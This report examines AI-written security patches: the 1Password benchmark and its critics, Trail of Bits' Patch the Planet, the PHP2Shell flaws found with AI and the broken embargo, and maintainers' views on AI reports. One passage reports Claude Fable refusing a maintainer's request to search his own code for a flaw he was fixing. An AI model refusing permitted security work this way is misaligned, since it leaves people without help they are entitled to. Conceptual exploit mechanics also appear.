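| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open | 49.3% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the vulnerability open and added a new one | 2.2% |

The last three rows add up to about 54%, which is the basis for the claim that half of AI patches don't work. The claim is true of these patches, but the vulnerabilities were unusually hard to fix and some prompts were wrong.

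The share of clean fixes depended heavily on the prompt. 1Password reports that it rose to 31% with carefully checked, correct guidance and fell to 15% with incorrect guidance. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post about the paper, gives nearly the same figure for incorrect guidance but 65.0% for correct guidance. The discrepancy matters because 65% would mean that a well-informed model usually succeeds even on hard repairs, but the reason for it is unclear.

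More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were also fragile. In Spring AI, an attacker could send text that the program would evaluate as code. Both models often disarmed certain characters in the text, but the proper fix was to switch to a restricted evaluator that could not run dangerous code. 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs*, the team's home page, puts robust fixes at 17% of all patches. In eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, Hoodlet described the 17% as a share of the clean fixes alone. The home page is probably right, since removing a third of the 26% leaves about 17%.

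### Problems with the grading

The automatic grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time, according to flyingpenguin. There were five possible grades, so some of the disagreements may have been about whether a patch that fixed the flaw had also changed other behaviour.

The graders also used the official fixes as an answer key, and one was wrong. The Linux maintainers' first fix for the kernel flaw, known as Copy Fail, contained an off-by-one error (a count or position that is wrong by one). They corrected it in the next change, but the answer key included only the first. Of 783 AI-written patches for Copy Fail, 248 had the same error, and the graders caught it in just 24. If they had caught it in all 248, the share of patches that added a new vulnerability could have risen from 4.5% to about 8%.

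The Chrome flaw was a use-after-free, like the 23-year-old one in OpenBSD. About 40% of the patches that took the right general approach just moved the bug into a function that runs later, and the graders marked many of them as clean fixes.

flyingpenguin presents these errors as reasons to reject the study, and they are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages. But both errors made the models look better than they were. Correcting them would lower the 26%, so they do not help anyone who thinks AI patches work well.

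More seriously, the study has no human baseline. Nobody gave the same six vulnerabilities to human developers with the same information and time, so it is unclear whether people would do better than 26%. The Linux maintainers' first fix was defective. According to flyingpenguin, the maintainers of the web server freenginx replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, and theirs let a client crash the server. PyCA also needed more than one fix for its wildcard checks. These cases show that skilled people also write incomplete patches, but there are too few of them to estimate how often.

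Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticises the paper's scholarship. The paper says there is very little earlier work on the subject and cites 19 sources, while a paper on a similar benchmark from about the same time cites 73. Three people in the industry read the paper, which it calls "peer review". Hussain also found arithmetic errors. These faults are a reason to read the paper warily, but they don't show whether any particular patch was good or bad.

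### Trail of Bits' reply

Trail of Bits published its reply, *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*, on 15 September. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises its main objections. Trail of Bits argued that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and that the researchers used the models' default reasoning settings instead of the highest available.

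Trail of Bits also counted how many patches stopped the exploit that came with each vulnerability. After excluding cases in which the model seemed to have used the official fix, it found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches did, or 86%. The firm warned that this figure greatly overstates the rate of successful repair.

The 86% and the 26% are compatible because they measure different things. In the file-server example, a patch that blocks `../` only in downloads would count towards the 86%, since the original attack now fails, but not towards the 26%, since previews still leak the file. A patch that refuses `minutes..final.pdf` would also count only towards the 86%. By 1Password's grades, about 48% of patches closed the original vulnerability, whatever else they did. If the two sets of patches are similar, more than a third of all patches stopped the known attack but left another way in. That estimate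 is rough, because Trail of Bits' count covers only about half as many patches and 1Password's graders made mistakes.

The objection about prompts is strong where a test forbids something any competent engineer would do, such as running the program. Tests with wrong guidance are more realistic, because bug reports often misidentify the cause and a developer in a hurry may pass the mistake on to an agent. But an average over right and wrong prompts depends on how many of each the researchers included, so the 26% is not a general success rate for AI patching.

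1Password has partly accepted this criticism. It says the first phase of the study modelled plausible limits on developers, including default settings and limited budgets, and that feedback suggested these limits may have held the agents back. It now thinks stronger verification should be tested next. Anthropic, which commented on the results at 1Password's request, also recommended stronger verification, with the patched program being run instead of a model inspecting the code, and experts remaining the final reviewers.

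The reply also includes data on human and agent patches from Trail of Bits' consulting work and Patch the Planet. Real engagements are closer than a benchmark to the programme's working conditions, but the firm is assessing its own work. A convincing comparison would need outsiders to judge the patches without knowing who or what wrote them.

1Password and Trail of Bits both have an interest in the outcome. 1Password launched a research team with the study, and the striking failure rate it reported brought the company press coverage. OpenAI pays Trail of Bits to run a programme meant to produce working patches. The two firms are also closely connected. According to Hussain, a former Trail of Bits employee, all three people who wrote the study worked there immediately before joining 1Password. 1Password has released all 6,480 patches and its grading tools, so others can check its results without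 relying on either firm.

### The patching-bugs and regression-hunt plugins

Trail of Bits released its two plugins in a separate article, *Your AI agent fixed the bug, but what else did it change?* An agent uses patching-bugs to develop a patch and regression-hunt to check for regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work.

Developing a patch and looking for its side effects require different tests. On the file server, an agent developing the patch would repeat the attack until it failed. To find regressions, it could request thousands of harmless files from the old and new versions and compare the responses. The comparison would immediately show that the new version refuses to serve `minutes..final.pdf`.

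Such checks could catch many of the patches in the table's second row, which fixed the vulnerability but changed other behaviour. They would help less with the largest group of failures. The preview function leaks the payslips in both versions, so comparing them shows no difference. Finding that second route takes variant analysis starting from the newly reported flaw, similar to the search Trail of Bits ran on the Rust compiler.

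### Other tests of AI patches

Independent tests suggest that the best agents succeed more often than 1Password's average, but still fail on many vulnerabilities. PatchBench, a September 2026 benchmark, has 213 tasks in C and C++ covering a variety of vulnerabilities, not only complex ones. Wheeler reports that its researchers guarded against memorised fixes and checked that each patch removed the flaw itself and kept the program working. Agents succeeded roughly half the time. The best agent solved 59% of the tasks, and 31% were not solved by any agent.

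Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) found higher rates of correct fixes on 63 vulnerabilities from real open-source projects. The best set-ups correctly fixed about 45 (71%) in early 2026, compared with 33 (52%) in the team's 2025 baseline. The team chose the vulnerabilities for variety rather than difficulty, which helps explain why its rates were higher than 1Password's. The rapid improvement suggests that results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 understate what newer models can do.

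Incomplete fixes appear in smaller tests too. In *CVE-Bench*, one developer gave five models twenty real vulnerabilities to fix and checked the patches with security tests based on the maintainers' fixes. Several models repeatedly left the vulnerability open in another branch of the same logic. The developer considered this the most dangerous failure, because such a patch looks finished and only a sharp-eyed security researcher would notice the remaining vulnerability.

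The best comparison between AI-written and human-written patches comes from a study of ordinary bugs. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written pull requests for three projects. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and would have accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would turn down about half of the AI patches that had passed the automatic tests. The agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, which a human contributor would normally do.

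### What the results mean for patches that people review

All of these tests score an agent's work before anyone corrects it. In Patch the Planet, a Trail of Bits engineer first confirms the bug, and then the project's maintainer decides whether to merge the patch. The engineer can therefore reject wrong diagnoses, which badly hurt the results in 1Password's tests, and can send back or rewrite a weak patch. This makes the failure rate for first drafts a poor guide to the quality of the patches that users finally receive.

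The quality of the drafts still matters, because reviewers miss some bad patches. Suppose an engineer reviews 100 AI-written patches, accepts all the good ones and catches nine out of ten bad ones. If 26 of the 100 are good, the engineer also accepts about seven bad ones, roughly a fifth of all the patches accepted. If 59 are good, as with PatchBench's best agent, the engineer accepts about four bad ones, or 6% of those accepted. Nobody has published what share of bad patches the programme's reviewers catch.

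Reviewing patches also takes time. 1Password's researchers paid between $2 and $3 for each attempt, including an automatic check, but that doesn't cover the work of confirming that a patch is complete. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, Mierczuk and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a complex vulnerability well enough to judge a patch could usually have written one. If so, an AI draft saves little work on the hardest bugs. The argument applies more to a volunteer maintainer who receives a patch from a stranger than to Trail of Bits' engineers, who have to understand each bug anyway to confirm it.

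Many of the programme's repairs are also much simpler than the six in 1Password's study. A typical Scapy fix lets the program handle a packet that is too short. Wheeler thinks AI is especially good at fixes confined to one line or a few adjacent lines, once somebody has identified the problem. For such bugs, Team Atlanta's results are probably a better guide than 1Password's, which are more relevant to flaws that span several parts of a program.

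The programme's public record doesn't show how well its AI-written patches work. Maintainers have merged about 70% of the patches on the tracker, but a merge shows only that a maintainer found no reason to refuse the patch. The count also doesn't separate AI-written patches from human-written ones. Trail of Bits' launch-day list, for instance, includes eight fixes that aiohttp's maintainers wrote. Trail of Bits quotes one maintainer as saying the patches they received "only needed minor tweaks on our side", which is encouraging, but it is a single comment selected by the firm.

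Mierczuk and colleagues examined two patches from Patch the Planet and concluded that their tool would have helped reveal the limits of AI patching there. Two patches are too few to establish an error rate for a programme that had written 679. A fairer test would take a random sample of merged patches, have independent experts look for other ways to trigger each flaw, and do the same for human-written patches for similar bugs.

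## The PHP vulnerabilities of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, released emergency updates for two critical vulnerabilities known together as PHP2Shell. Calif had found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and reported it in August, during an audit under Patch the Planet. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the updates set off mass patching worldwide. OpenAI called the flaws "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" (quoted in *PHP2Shell*, Constantin, 2026).

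PHP runs on a web server and builds pages when visitors ask for them. On a shop's website, for example, PHP code might look up the price of a pair of boots and insert it into the page. WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, which many people use to run websites without programming, depend on it. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) cites estimates that more than 70% of websites use PHP. Many devices with a settings page use it too. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria mentions 12-year-old home routers, Cisco appliances and network storage.

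### The two flaws

Both flaws can occur when PHP has to abandon a task halfway. PHP limits the memory each request can use, through a setting called `memory_limit`, so that one badly written page cannot use up the server's memory. A request that reaches the limit ends with an error. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays several of the language's core developers, describes CVE-2026-109618 in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). A request that reached the limit at the wrong moment could leave some of PHP's internal data only partly filled in. PHP could later treat that data as valid and corrupt its own memory.

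Suppose PHP sets aside memory to record where a piece of text is stored and how long the text is. If memory runs out before PHP fills in the record, the record still contains whatever bytes were there before. Code that later uses the record may treat those bytes as a real location and write there.

CVE-2026-109619 is a use-after-free, like the 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. It affects workers, the processes that handle visitors' requests one after another. A fatal error at the wrong point could leave a worker with a pointer to memory that belonged to an earlier request, and a later request could then use that memory.

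Both flaws have a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, but the 70% of websites that use PHP were not all equally exposed, because the danger depends on how a server runs PHP. In a set-up called mod_php, PHP runs inside the Apache web server. There, a stranger's request can trigger the memory-limit flaw before any of the site's own code runs, and researchers achieved remote code execution with default settings. PHP-FPM, a common alternative, runs PHP in separate processes. Researchers achieved remote code execution there too, but only through an application's code. The person who reported the stale-pointer flaw demonstrated an attack on one real application under mod_php.

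Like zlib's `gzwrite` flaw, both flaws depend on a failure that ordinary tests rarely simulate. Calif's *php2shell* traces the danger in PHP to 2004, when researcher Stefan Esser found the first remotely exploitable vulnerability involving the memory limit. Esser considered it too critical to publish his exploit, but two commercial exploit vendors privately developed their own.

### Timeline

Most of the dates before the leak come from the PHP Foundation. All times are in UTC.

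| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of the memory-limit flaw, and work on a fix stalls |
| Earlier in 2026 | The Foundation and the funding body Alpha-Omega scan PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos |
| 30 July 2026 | Calif begins its audit under Patch the Planet |
| 11 August | Calif reports remote code execution through the memory-limit flaw, and OpenAI separately reports the same root cause |
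| 24 August | Wiz, a cloud security company, reports further ways to attack PHP |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 16 October | Chainguard, a software distributor, finds the problem itself after a tip |
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers circulate online |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake, then deletes it |
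| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled time of PHP's release of versions 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35 |
| 23 October | PHP publishes an advisory on a third, related flaw |
| 26 October | Red Code, a security firm, reports a successful attack on a decoy server |
| 23 November | SecurityWeek reports another related flaw, phpAfterShell |

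### Why the fix stalled for two years

In 2024 the French security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first external audit in years, with money from the Sovereign Tech Agency. *Security audit of PHP* (Solar Designer, 2025) lists 17 security issues from the audit, two of them high severity, and ten informative findings. While fixing one of them, a core developer working for the PHP Foundation noticed the first signs of the memory-limit flaw. Someone described a theoretical attack, but nobody found a concrete way to carry it out, and bugs with a clear impact took priority.

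PHP's security team drew up several fixes, but each would have caused other problems, as Constantin (2026) explains in *A structural failure*. One broke backward compatibility, so some existing websites could have stopped working after an update. Another risked giving attackers a new way to knock servers offline. A third required changes to thousands of extensions, add-ons that other people write and maintain, and the team saw no way to coordinate those changes.

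The team decided by consensus and feared making the wrong choice, so work stopped and restarted over months. Few people knew PHP's engine well enough to do the work, and they had many other duties. The PHP Foundation wrote that "the delay was a structural failure" and blamed the team's decision-making and lack of resources. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, says officials took no action after the 2024 audit. That is too strong if the Foundation's account is accurate, though the unfinished repairs did not make users any safer.

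The delay is easier to understand because the team knew that every repair had a definite downside, while the attack was still hypothetical. The team weighed the problem differently once there was a working attack. Calif had been auditing PHP for less than two weeks when it wrote to Volker Dusch, the Foundation's AI security engineer, and asked to meet urgently. Dusch told Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, that Calif had a minimal exploit running in a Docker container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Once the security team had seen it, everyone agreed the problem was real.

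From 11 August, the fix was the top priority for everyone working on security at the Foundation. It was released 71 days later, within the customary 90 days. The faulty pattern could occur in many parts of PHP's C code, and missing one instance would have meant another emergency release. "We have to fix every place where this happens," Dusch said. Three developers whom the Foundation pays full time did most of that work, at times around the clock.

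The Foundation says a person works on every patch, so the episode does not show that AI can write fixes this difficult. The model instead helped Calif prove that an attack was possible, which ended two years of hesitation over what to fix and how urgently.

### Who found what

Accounts of the discovery differ in emphasis. OpenAI wrote that it had "led a coalition" of maintainers, researchers and security providers over two months. It credited Calif with identifying a critical flaw, Wiz with independently discovering both flaws, and PHP's maintainers with leading the fixes and the release. The Foundation's account begins with its own developer in 2024 and gives OpenAI no leading role. Calif credits the two discoveries to itself, OpenAI and Wiz, but does not say who found which flaw.

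The accounts of the memory-limit flaw are consistent. PHP's developer noticed the underlying problem in 2024. On 11 August 2026, Ryan A, a researcher at Calif, reported an unconditional route from it to remote code execution, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Wiz and OpenAI later found further routes. Greig adds that Calif credited another researcher on social media with first discovering the vulnerability and developing an exploit, so Calif's part involved more than one person.

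It is less clear who reported the stale-pointer flaw, because the Foundation refers only to "the reporter". OpenAI credits Calif with one flaw and Wiz with both, so Wiz is the most likely reporter, though Calif's joint credit means it could have been someone else. Greig also lists Trail of Bits among the firms that found the same vulnerabilities. The Foundation says only that Trail of Bits had "more recently" been auditing PHP, so Trail of Bits probably found them later.

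The two reports on one day are limited evidence that the flaw had become easy to find, because the two searches had much in common. Calif was using an OpenAI model in a programme that OpenAI runs, and OpenAI's own researchers probably used similar models. Wiz's report and Chainguard's later discovery are better evidence that others could find it.

The Foundation has given no results for the earlier scan with Claude Mythos. It mentions Mythos as one of several tools that PHP's security team has tried, along with OpenAI's Daybreak Red, which the team uses to check reports and exploits. Comparing the models from this episode would require knowing what each one examined and what instructions it had.

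### Preparing the release in secret

Most users get PHP from Linux distributions such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, or from ready-made containers. Each supplier had to prepare its own copy of the fix. The PHP team supports only version 8.2 and later, but because the flaws were so severe, it also helped others adapt the fix for older versions.

OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the PHP team did not know directly. The team also worked with Cloudflare and other companies that run web application firewalls, which filter out malicious traffic before it reaches a website. New firewall rules from these companies could protect sites whose owners had not yet installed the update.

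Some of this preparation clearly worked. On the day of the release, Stewart (2026), in *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, told customers of WordPress.com, a large host, that their sites were already safe and they needed to do nothing. But the preparation also meant that more people had to keep the vulnerabilities secret. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, says close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo by the end.

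### How the embargo broke

The release was planned for Thursday 22 October, but on Tuesday afternoon the two CVE numbers began to spread on forums and social media, with the wrong release time and an incorrect severity score of 10.0. No technical details leaked at that point. One of the people who posted the numbers, a Hacker News user, later apologised. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user wanted to warn administrators who update PHP on a four-week cycle and did not know about the embargo.

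The Foundation brought the release forward by a day. It did not release the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it, and many users would have had no easy way to update. That evening Calif mistakenly published its video, which showed the attack working against several targets and revealed more about the flaws. Copies kept circulating after Calif deleted it, and the Foundation says the video sped up other people's work on exploits.

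Chainguard then published container images with the fix more than six hours before the official release. Attackers could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. The Foundation said the early publication "disregarded weeks of work by many parties toward a coordinated disclosure".

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision in a post summarised in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). His reasons were that the bug had been easy to find and exploit, much about the fix was already public, and several vendors had confirmed attacks. He argued that disclosure guidelines permit an early release once there is evidence of exploitation. He noted that anyone could use the fixed images, not only Chainguard's customers.

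Adermann, who wrote the Foundation's statement, replied that the vendors had reported only attempts to probe and exploit PHP, and that nobody had confirmed a working exploit. He said Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team, whereas Lorenc said he immediately notified the group. Both accounts could be true if Lorenc told the vendors' group but not PHP's maintainers. Barnes sided with Adermann, arguing that somebody is always probing and that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it.

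Lorenc and Adermann disagree mainly over what counts as exploitation. An attempt by someone who knows the flaw is more alarming than routine scanning, even if it fails. Amazon later published evidence of such an attempt. But the official release was only hours away, and the early images helped only people who used Chainguard's software. Nobody has linked a break-in to the early release, although it did create a risk.

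### Attacks and damage

Amazon recorded the earliest attempt it knows of to exploit the flaw on 17 October, through MadPot, its network of decoy machines. Tsai (2026) quotes this finding from Amazon's CJ Moses in *PHP2Shell*. The attempt came four days before the patches, as InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) points out, and three days before the CVE numbers spread. It could have come from someone who had heard about the flaw, someone who had discovered it independently, or even a participant in the embargo testing an attack.

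OpenAI said AI had found the flaw before attackers did. Amazon's record doesn't contradict this, because Calif and OpenAI had reported the flaw 67 days earlier. But it does show that attackers had found the flaw too before users could install the fix. No one can rule out an earlier, undetected attack.

Evidence that attacks had succeeded came after the release. At 19:00 UTC on 21 October, Recorded Future knew of attempted attacks but could not establish how many had worked (*PHP2Shell Exploitation*, 2026). Five days later, Red Code's *PHP2Shell security flaws now sucessfully exploited in the wild* (2026) described an attack on a decoy server run by the researcher Adel Karimi. The server used PHP 8.4.26 with mod_php, one version behind the fix, and the traffic strongly suggested that the attacker had run code rather than only crashed PHP.

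At about the same time, Sanabria had seen no evidence of a breach at any real organisation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gives a similar account. A much more dramatic headline on 4 November, above an article by Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described a new exploit that "ravages servers". The headline names no victims, and the other reports do not support damage on that scale. Victims do not always notice or disclose a break-in, so some organisations may still have been breached.

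The clearest harm was disruption. Greig reports that hundreds of websites went offline on release day because their owners wanted to avoid an attack or needed to install the fix. They included German and Finnish government sites and some European hospital and school sites, according to an article in *The Atlantic* quoted in *A.I. Has Made It Easy to Brute Force the Internet* (Heer, 2026). InfoQ reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update, and how to tell whether it had arrived. The last question can be difficult to answer because distributions often add a fix to an older version without adopting PHP's new version number.

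No one has published an estimate of what the downtime and emergency work cost. Much of it was a reasonable precaution, since shutting a website for an afternoon is usually better than losing its customer data.

Many servers will remain vulnerable. Greig cites an analysis by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them (15%) used versions that its developers no longer support, and only 85,000 (under 2%) were running the latest release before the emergency. The count measures how widely PHP is exposed, not how many machines an attacker could take over, and one address can serve many websites. Cisco Talos, a security research group, estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems may never receive a patch.

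### The flaws that followed

Two days after the release, PHP's developers published an advisory about a third flaw in the same area, in a feature that tracks the progress of file uploads. They advised administrators to turn the feature off until the next regular release, a precaution the first advisory had already included. Fadilpašić (2026) described the flaw as major in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, but Dusch called it minor in comparison because an attack requires very particular conditions.

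In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a flaw in how PHP handles sessions, the data a website keeps about each visitor. If something interrupts PHP while it is replacing a session's data, an attacker who controls the new data may be able to run code. This flaw also involves an interrupted operation, which suggests that Dusch was right to worry about missing a place, though it may need a different repair from the one the team made in October.

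### Report load and reforms

AI has given PHP's security team better evidence but also more reports to read. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. That is about seven such reports a week, and about seven for every CVE. The team uses AI to check reports and group those with the same root cause, but a person makes each decision.

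The PHP Foundation began expanding its security work before Calif's report. In May it created an Ecosystem Security Team to help with triage, coordination and making PHP harder to attack. The news site daily.dev says a grant from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation initiative, pays for the team, and that Dusch's full-time post was initially for six months. A developer joined in July to help handle reports, and another in September to strengthen the code.

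The security team now also encourages compromise and can decide by majority, so one unresolved objection should no longer hold up a fix. The Foundation says its leadership would hear much sooner if a fix for a serious vulnerability stalled.

These reforms address the decision process that the Foundation blamed, but a majority can still choose a repair that breaks websites. The lack of resources will also return if the money runs out, and a six-month post is only a short-term remedy. The Foundation says it could not have had several people working on the flaws full time without its existing funding. Dusch asked companies that make money from PHP to contribute.

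### Can a rumour be enough to find a vulnerability?

Two months before the PHP leak, the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy (2026) argued in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that AI agents were making embargoes ineffective. He based the argument on a fix he had just released for cohttp, a library for web programs written in the language OCaml. The flaw let an attacker read files outside the permitted folder, much as the `../payslips.pdf` request did on the imaginary file server.

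Before studying the patch, Madhavapeddy asked his own agents to look for problems of that general kind in the affected code. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related issues, and an agent wrote a working exploit against his local server in under a minute. Madhavapeddy later opened a public pull request with the fix so that more people could check it. About ten minutes afterwards, his website began to receive requests that tried the same attack.

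He concluded that keeping the details secret no longer protects users, because an agent needs only a rough hint and can work out the rest itself. A question on a mailing list or an odd change in a forgotten copy of the code might be enough of a hint. In a post the next day, Madhavapeddy (2026) wrote that knowing that a bug exists now matters more than the fix.

His article cites several figures in support:

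- In an experiment by Fang and colleagues, an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when it had their CVE descriptions, and 7% without them. That is 13 against one.
- Google's *M-Trends 2026* puts the average time from patch to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that attacks now begin before the patch. In 2018–19 it was about 63 days.
- Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a Python tool, nine hours after its advisory. For Langflow, which people use to build AI systems, the gap was 20 hours.

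This evidence shows how quickly attackers act more clearly than it shows how much a rumour helps them. A CVE description identifies the flaw, often in some detail, and the marimo and Langflow attempts followed public advisories. A negative average can also arise when attackers find flaws themselves, without a leak. The probes of Madhavapeddy's website followed a public patch, and bots constantly try this kind of request on web servers, so the timing may have been partly coincidence. His experiment with DeepSeek is the most relevant evidence, but he already knew which code to examine.

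The PHP case is a better test because Chainguard started with less information. Lorenc says one of the original researchers told the company on Friday 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the problem using its own tools and a frontier model, with a basic prompt to look for serious vulnerabilities in PHP. If this is accurate, knowing only that the problem was in PHP was enough to find it, even though PHP's own experts had spent two years without finding a practical attack.

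One reason for caution is that Lorenc was defending a disputed decision, and a bug that was easy to find made the early release look more reasonable. Another is that Chainguard is a security company with specialist tools. It learned only on Saturday, after receiving the full details, that some of its findings matched the original report. An attacker would not have had that confirmation and might have spent time on the wrong findings.

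Public clues quickly led others to the right part of PHP. Before the release, people online suggested turning off the upload-progress feature, and the developer Vincent Schmalbach checked that step against PHP's source code, as Tsai records. PHP's official advisory later listed it as a precaution. When someone asked whether turning the feature off would be enough, the core developer Gina Peter Banyard answered that only an update would help and added, "I sadly know too much." Though well meant, this reply revealed that the problem went beyond one setting.

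Knowing where to look did not immediately give people a working attack. The Foundation examined several proofs of concept that circulated on the Tuesday evening, and none worked. Dusch said some that he checked worked only against specially altered containers. Around 26 October, days after the fix's source code became public, Sanabria still believed that every public exploit was useless. Calif and Trail of Bits had working exploits but kept them private. Karimi's decoy shows that at least one attacker had succeeded by then, so the lack of a working public exploit was not a reliable sign of safety.

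The difference from cohttp is probably due to the kind of bug. An attacker may need only one unusual request to read a file outside a folder, but must control many details at once to corrupt memory in a useful way. Embargoes may therefore still give maintainers time when a flaw is hard to exploit, even if others have learned that it exists. Madhavapeddy's conclusion is more persuasive for simple flaws, and maintainers should at least avoid discussing the fix in public before users can install it.

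PHP's embargo gave developers ten weeks to make a difficult repair and gave hosts and firewall companies a chance to prepare. Without it, attackers could have used the first public report to exploit the vulnerabilities before defenders had anything ready. The embargo was much less secure in its last few days, when nearly 100 vendors knew about the vulnerabilities, than in its first weeks.

InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Madhavapeddy's answer as faster patching and release. He points out that this is harder for open-source projects than for Google, which can send small updates directly to Chrome users. OCaml's developers, like PHP's, do not control the machines where their software runs. He also sees maintainers' limited capacity as the main bottleneck, which matches what happened at PHP.

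### OpenAI's plan for coordinated responses

OpenAI published its proposed process for handling such widespread flaws on the day of the release. The company said it had already found several other significant vulnerabilities and expected such findings to "increase sharply in the coming months". Zorz describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess its impact and test a fix. They also have AI models look for ways around the fix and for related bugs.
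2. Selected organisations get a head start, for example to adapt the fix to older versions or write firewall rules.
3. The responders involve governments. For PHP, these included the White House, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and international partners.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, hosts and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help operators install the fix.

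To decide whom to tell early, maintainers would consider how much an organisation protects others, how much time it needs, and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant would receive only the information its job requires. A company watching for attacks might get signs to look for in network logs, while one testing defences might get a working exploit. The group would reconsider its timetable if the flaw leaked, attacks began, a public patch revealed too much, or slow repairs put users at greater risk.

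Most of this is close to what PHP's team did. The leak exposed the plan's main difficulty, which is that telling more organisations protects more users but also makes a leak more likely. If, for illustration, each organisation had a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with 20 organisations and 63% with 100. Maintainers should therefore wait until late in the process to tell the largest group. OpenAI has asked for advice on this trade-off, on how long embargoes should last, and on how to fix old versions that no longer get updates.

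The plan would not by itself have resolved the dispute with Chainguard. It makes exploitation in the wild a reason to revisit the timetable, but Lorenc and Adermann disagreed about whether exploitation had occurred. Participants would need to agree beforehand whether a failed attack counts, who judges the evidence, and whether anyone may publish alone. Maintainers would also need a way to enforce those rules, such as excluding anyone who breaks them from the next embargo.

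Scale is another problem. Lorenc says Chainguard has been dealing with hundreds of disclosures a day for three months. Organising 100 vendors and several governments for each one would be impossible, so maintainers could use the process only for a few exceptional flaws. They would have to recognise those early, but PHP's team did not see the importance of its own finding in 2024.

OpenAI also asked whether governments or operators should be able to use a vulnerability to patch systems that they own or are authorised to manage but can no longer log in to. It imagined constant scanning of the whole internet that would warn a site's owner or repair the system automatically. Automatic repair could reach abandoned servers that ordinary updates will not fix, perhaps including many of the 758,000 addresses with unsupported versions of PHP. But it could break a working website with nobody there to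 restore it, and fear of breaking websites was one reason PHP's developers had delayed their own fix.

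## Why open-source maintainers are divided over AI

In September 2026 Benjamin Samuels of Trail of Bits discussed Patch the Planet on *FLOSS Weekly Episode 880*, part of a podcast about open-source software. The host, Bennett (2026), presented the programme as help with "the fallout from AI coding and vulnerability research". His episode notes also refer to a "polarized response to LLMs" (large language models).

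Patch the Planet sends maintainers both bug reports and code, and maintainers can disagree about each separately. A project can refuse AI-written patches and still fix a bug that somebody found with AI. Many maintainers use AI themselves while complaining about what strangers send them.

### cURL's experience

Daniel Stenberg, who leads cURL, said in 2025 that "AI slop", or low-quality AI-generated material, was overwhelming the project's vulnerability reports. Even a false report takes up maintainers' time because, as Stenberg wrote on one of his slides, security issues "trump all other activities and demand immediate attention". A feature request can wait, but a report that strangers can take over users' machines might be true, so someone has to stop other work to check it.

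cURL also paid rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities, which made junk worth sending. Suppose one in 100 machine-written reports earns $500. The sender makes $5 on average for a few minutes' work, while a maintainer who spends an hour on each report gives up 100 hours to learn of one bug. cURL stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

A day later, Stenberg gave a keynote at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), he described a stream of poor reports but also said AI tools sometimes find flaws that other tools have missed. By April his view was much more favourable. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) quotes him as saying that cURL had "stopped getting AI slop security reports" and was receiving a growing number of good ones, almost all made with AI's help.

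Ending the rewards probably helped, but better models probably did too. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, describes a "marked improvement" in the reports that open-source projects and companies received a few months into the year. These projects and companies are unlikely to have all changed their reward schemes at once.

Good reports do not necessarily mean less work, because each real bug also needs a fix. cURL's maintainers now spend their time more productively, but a rising number of real vulnerabilities can take up as much of a small team's week as low-quality AI-generated reports did.

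### How much work AI adds

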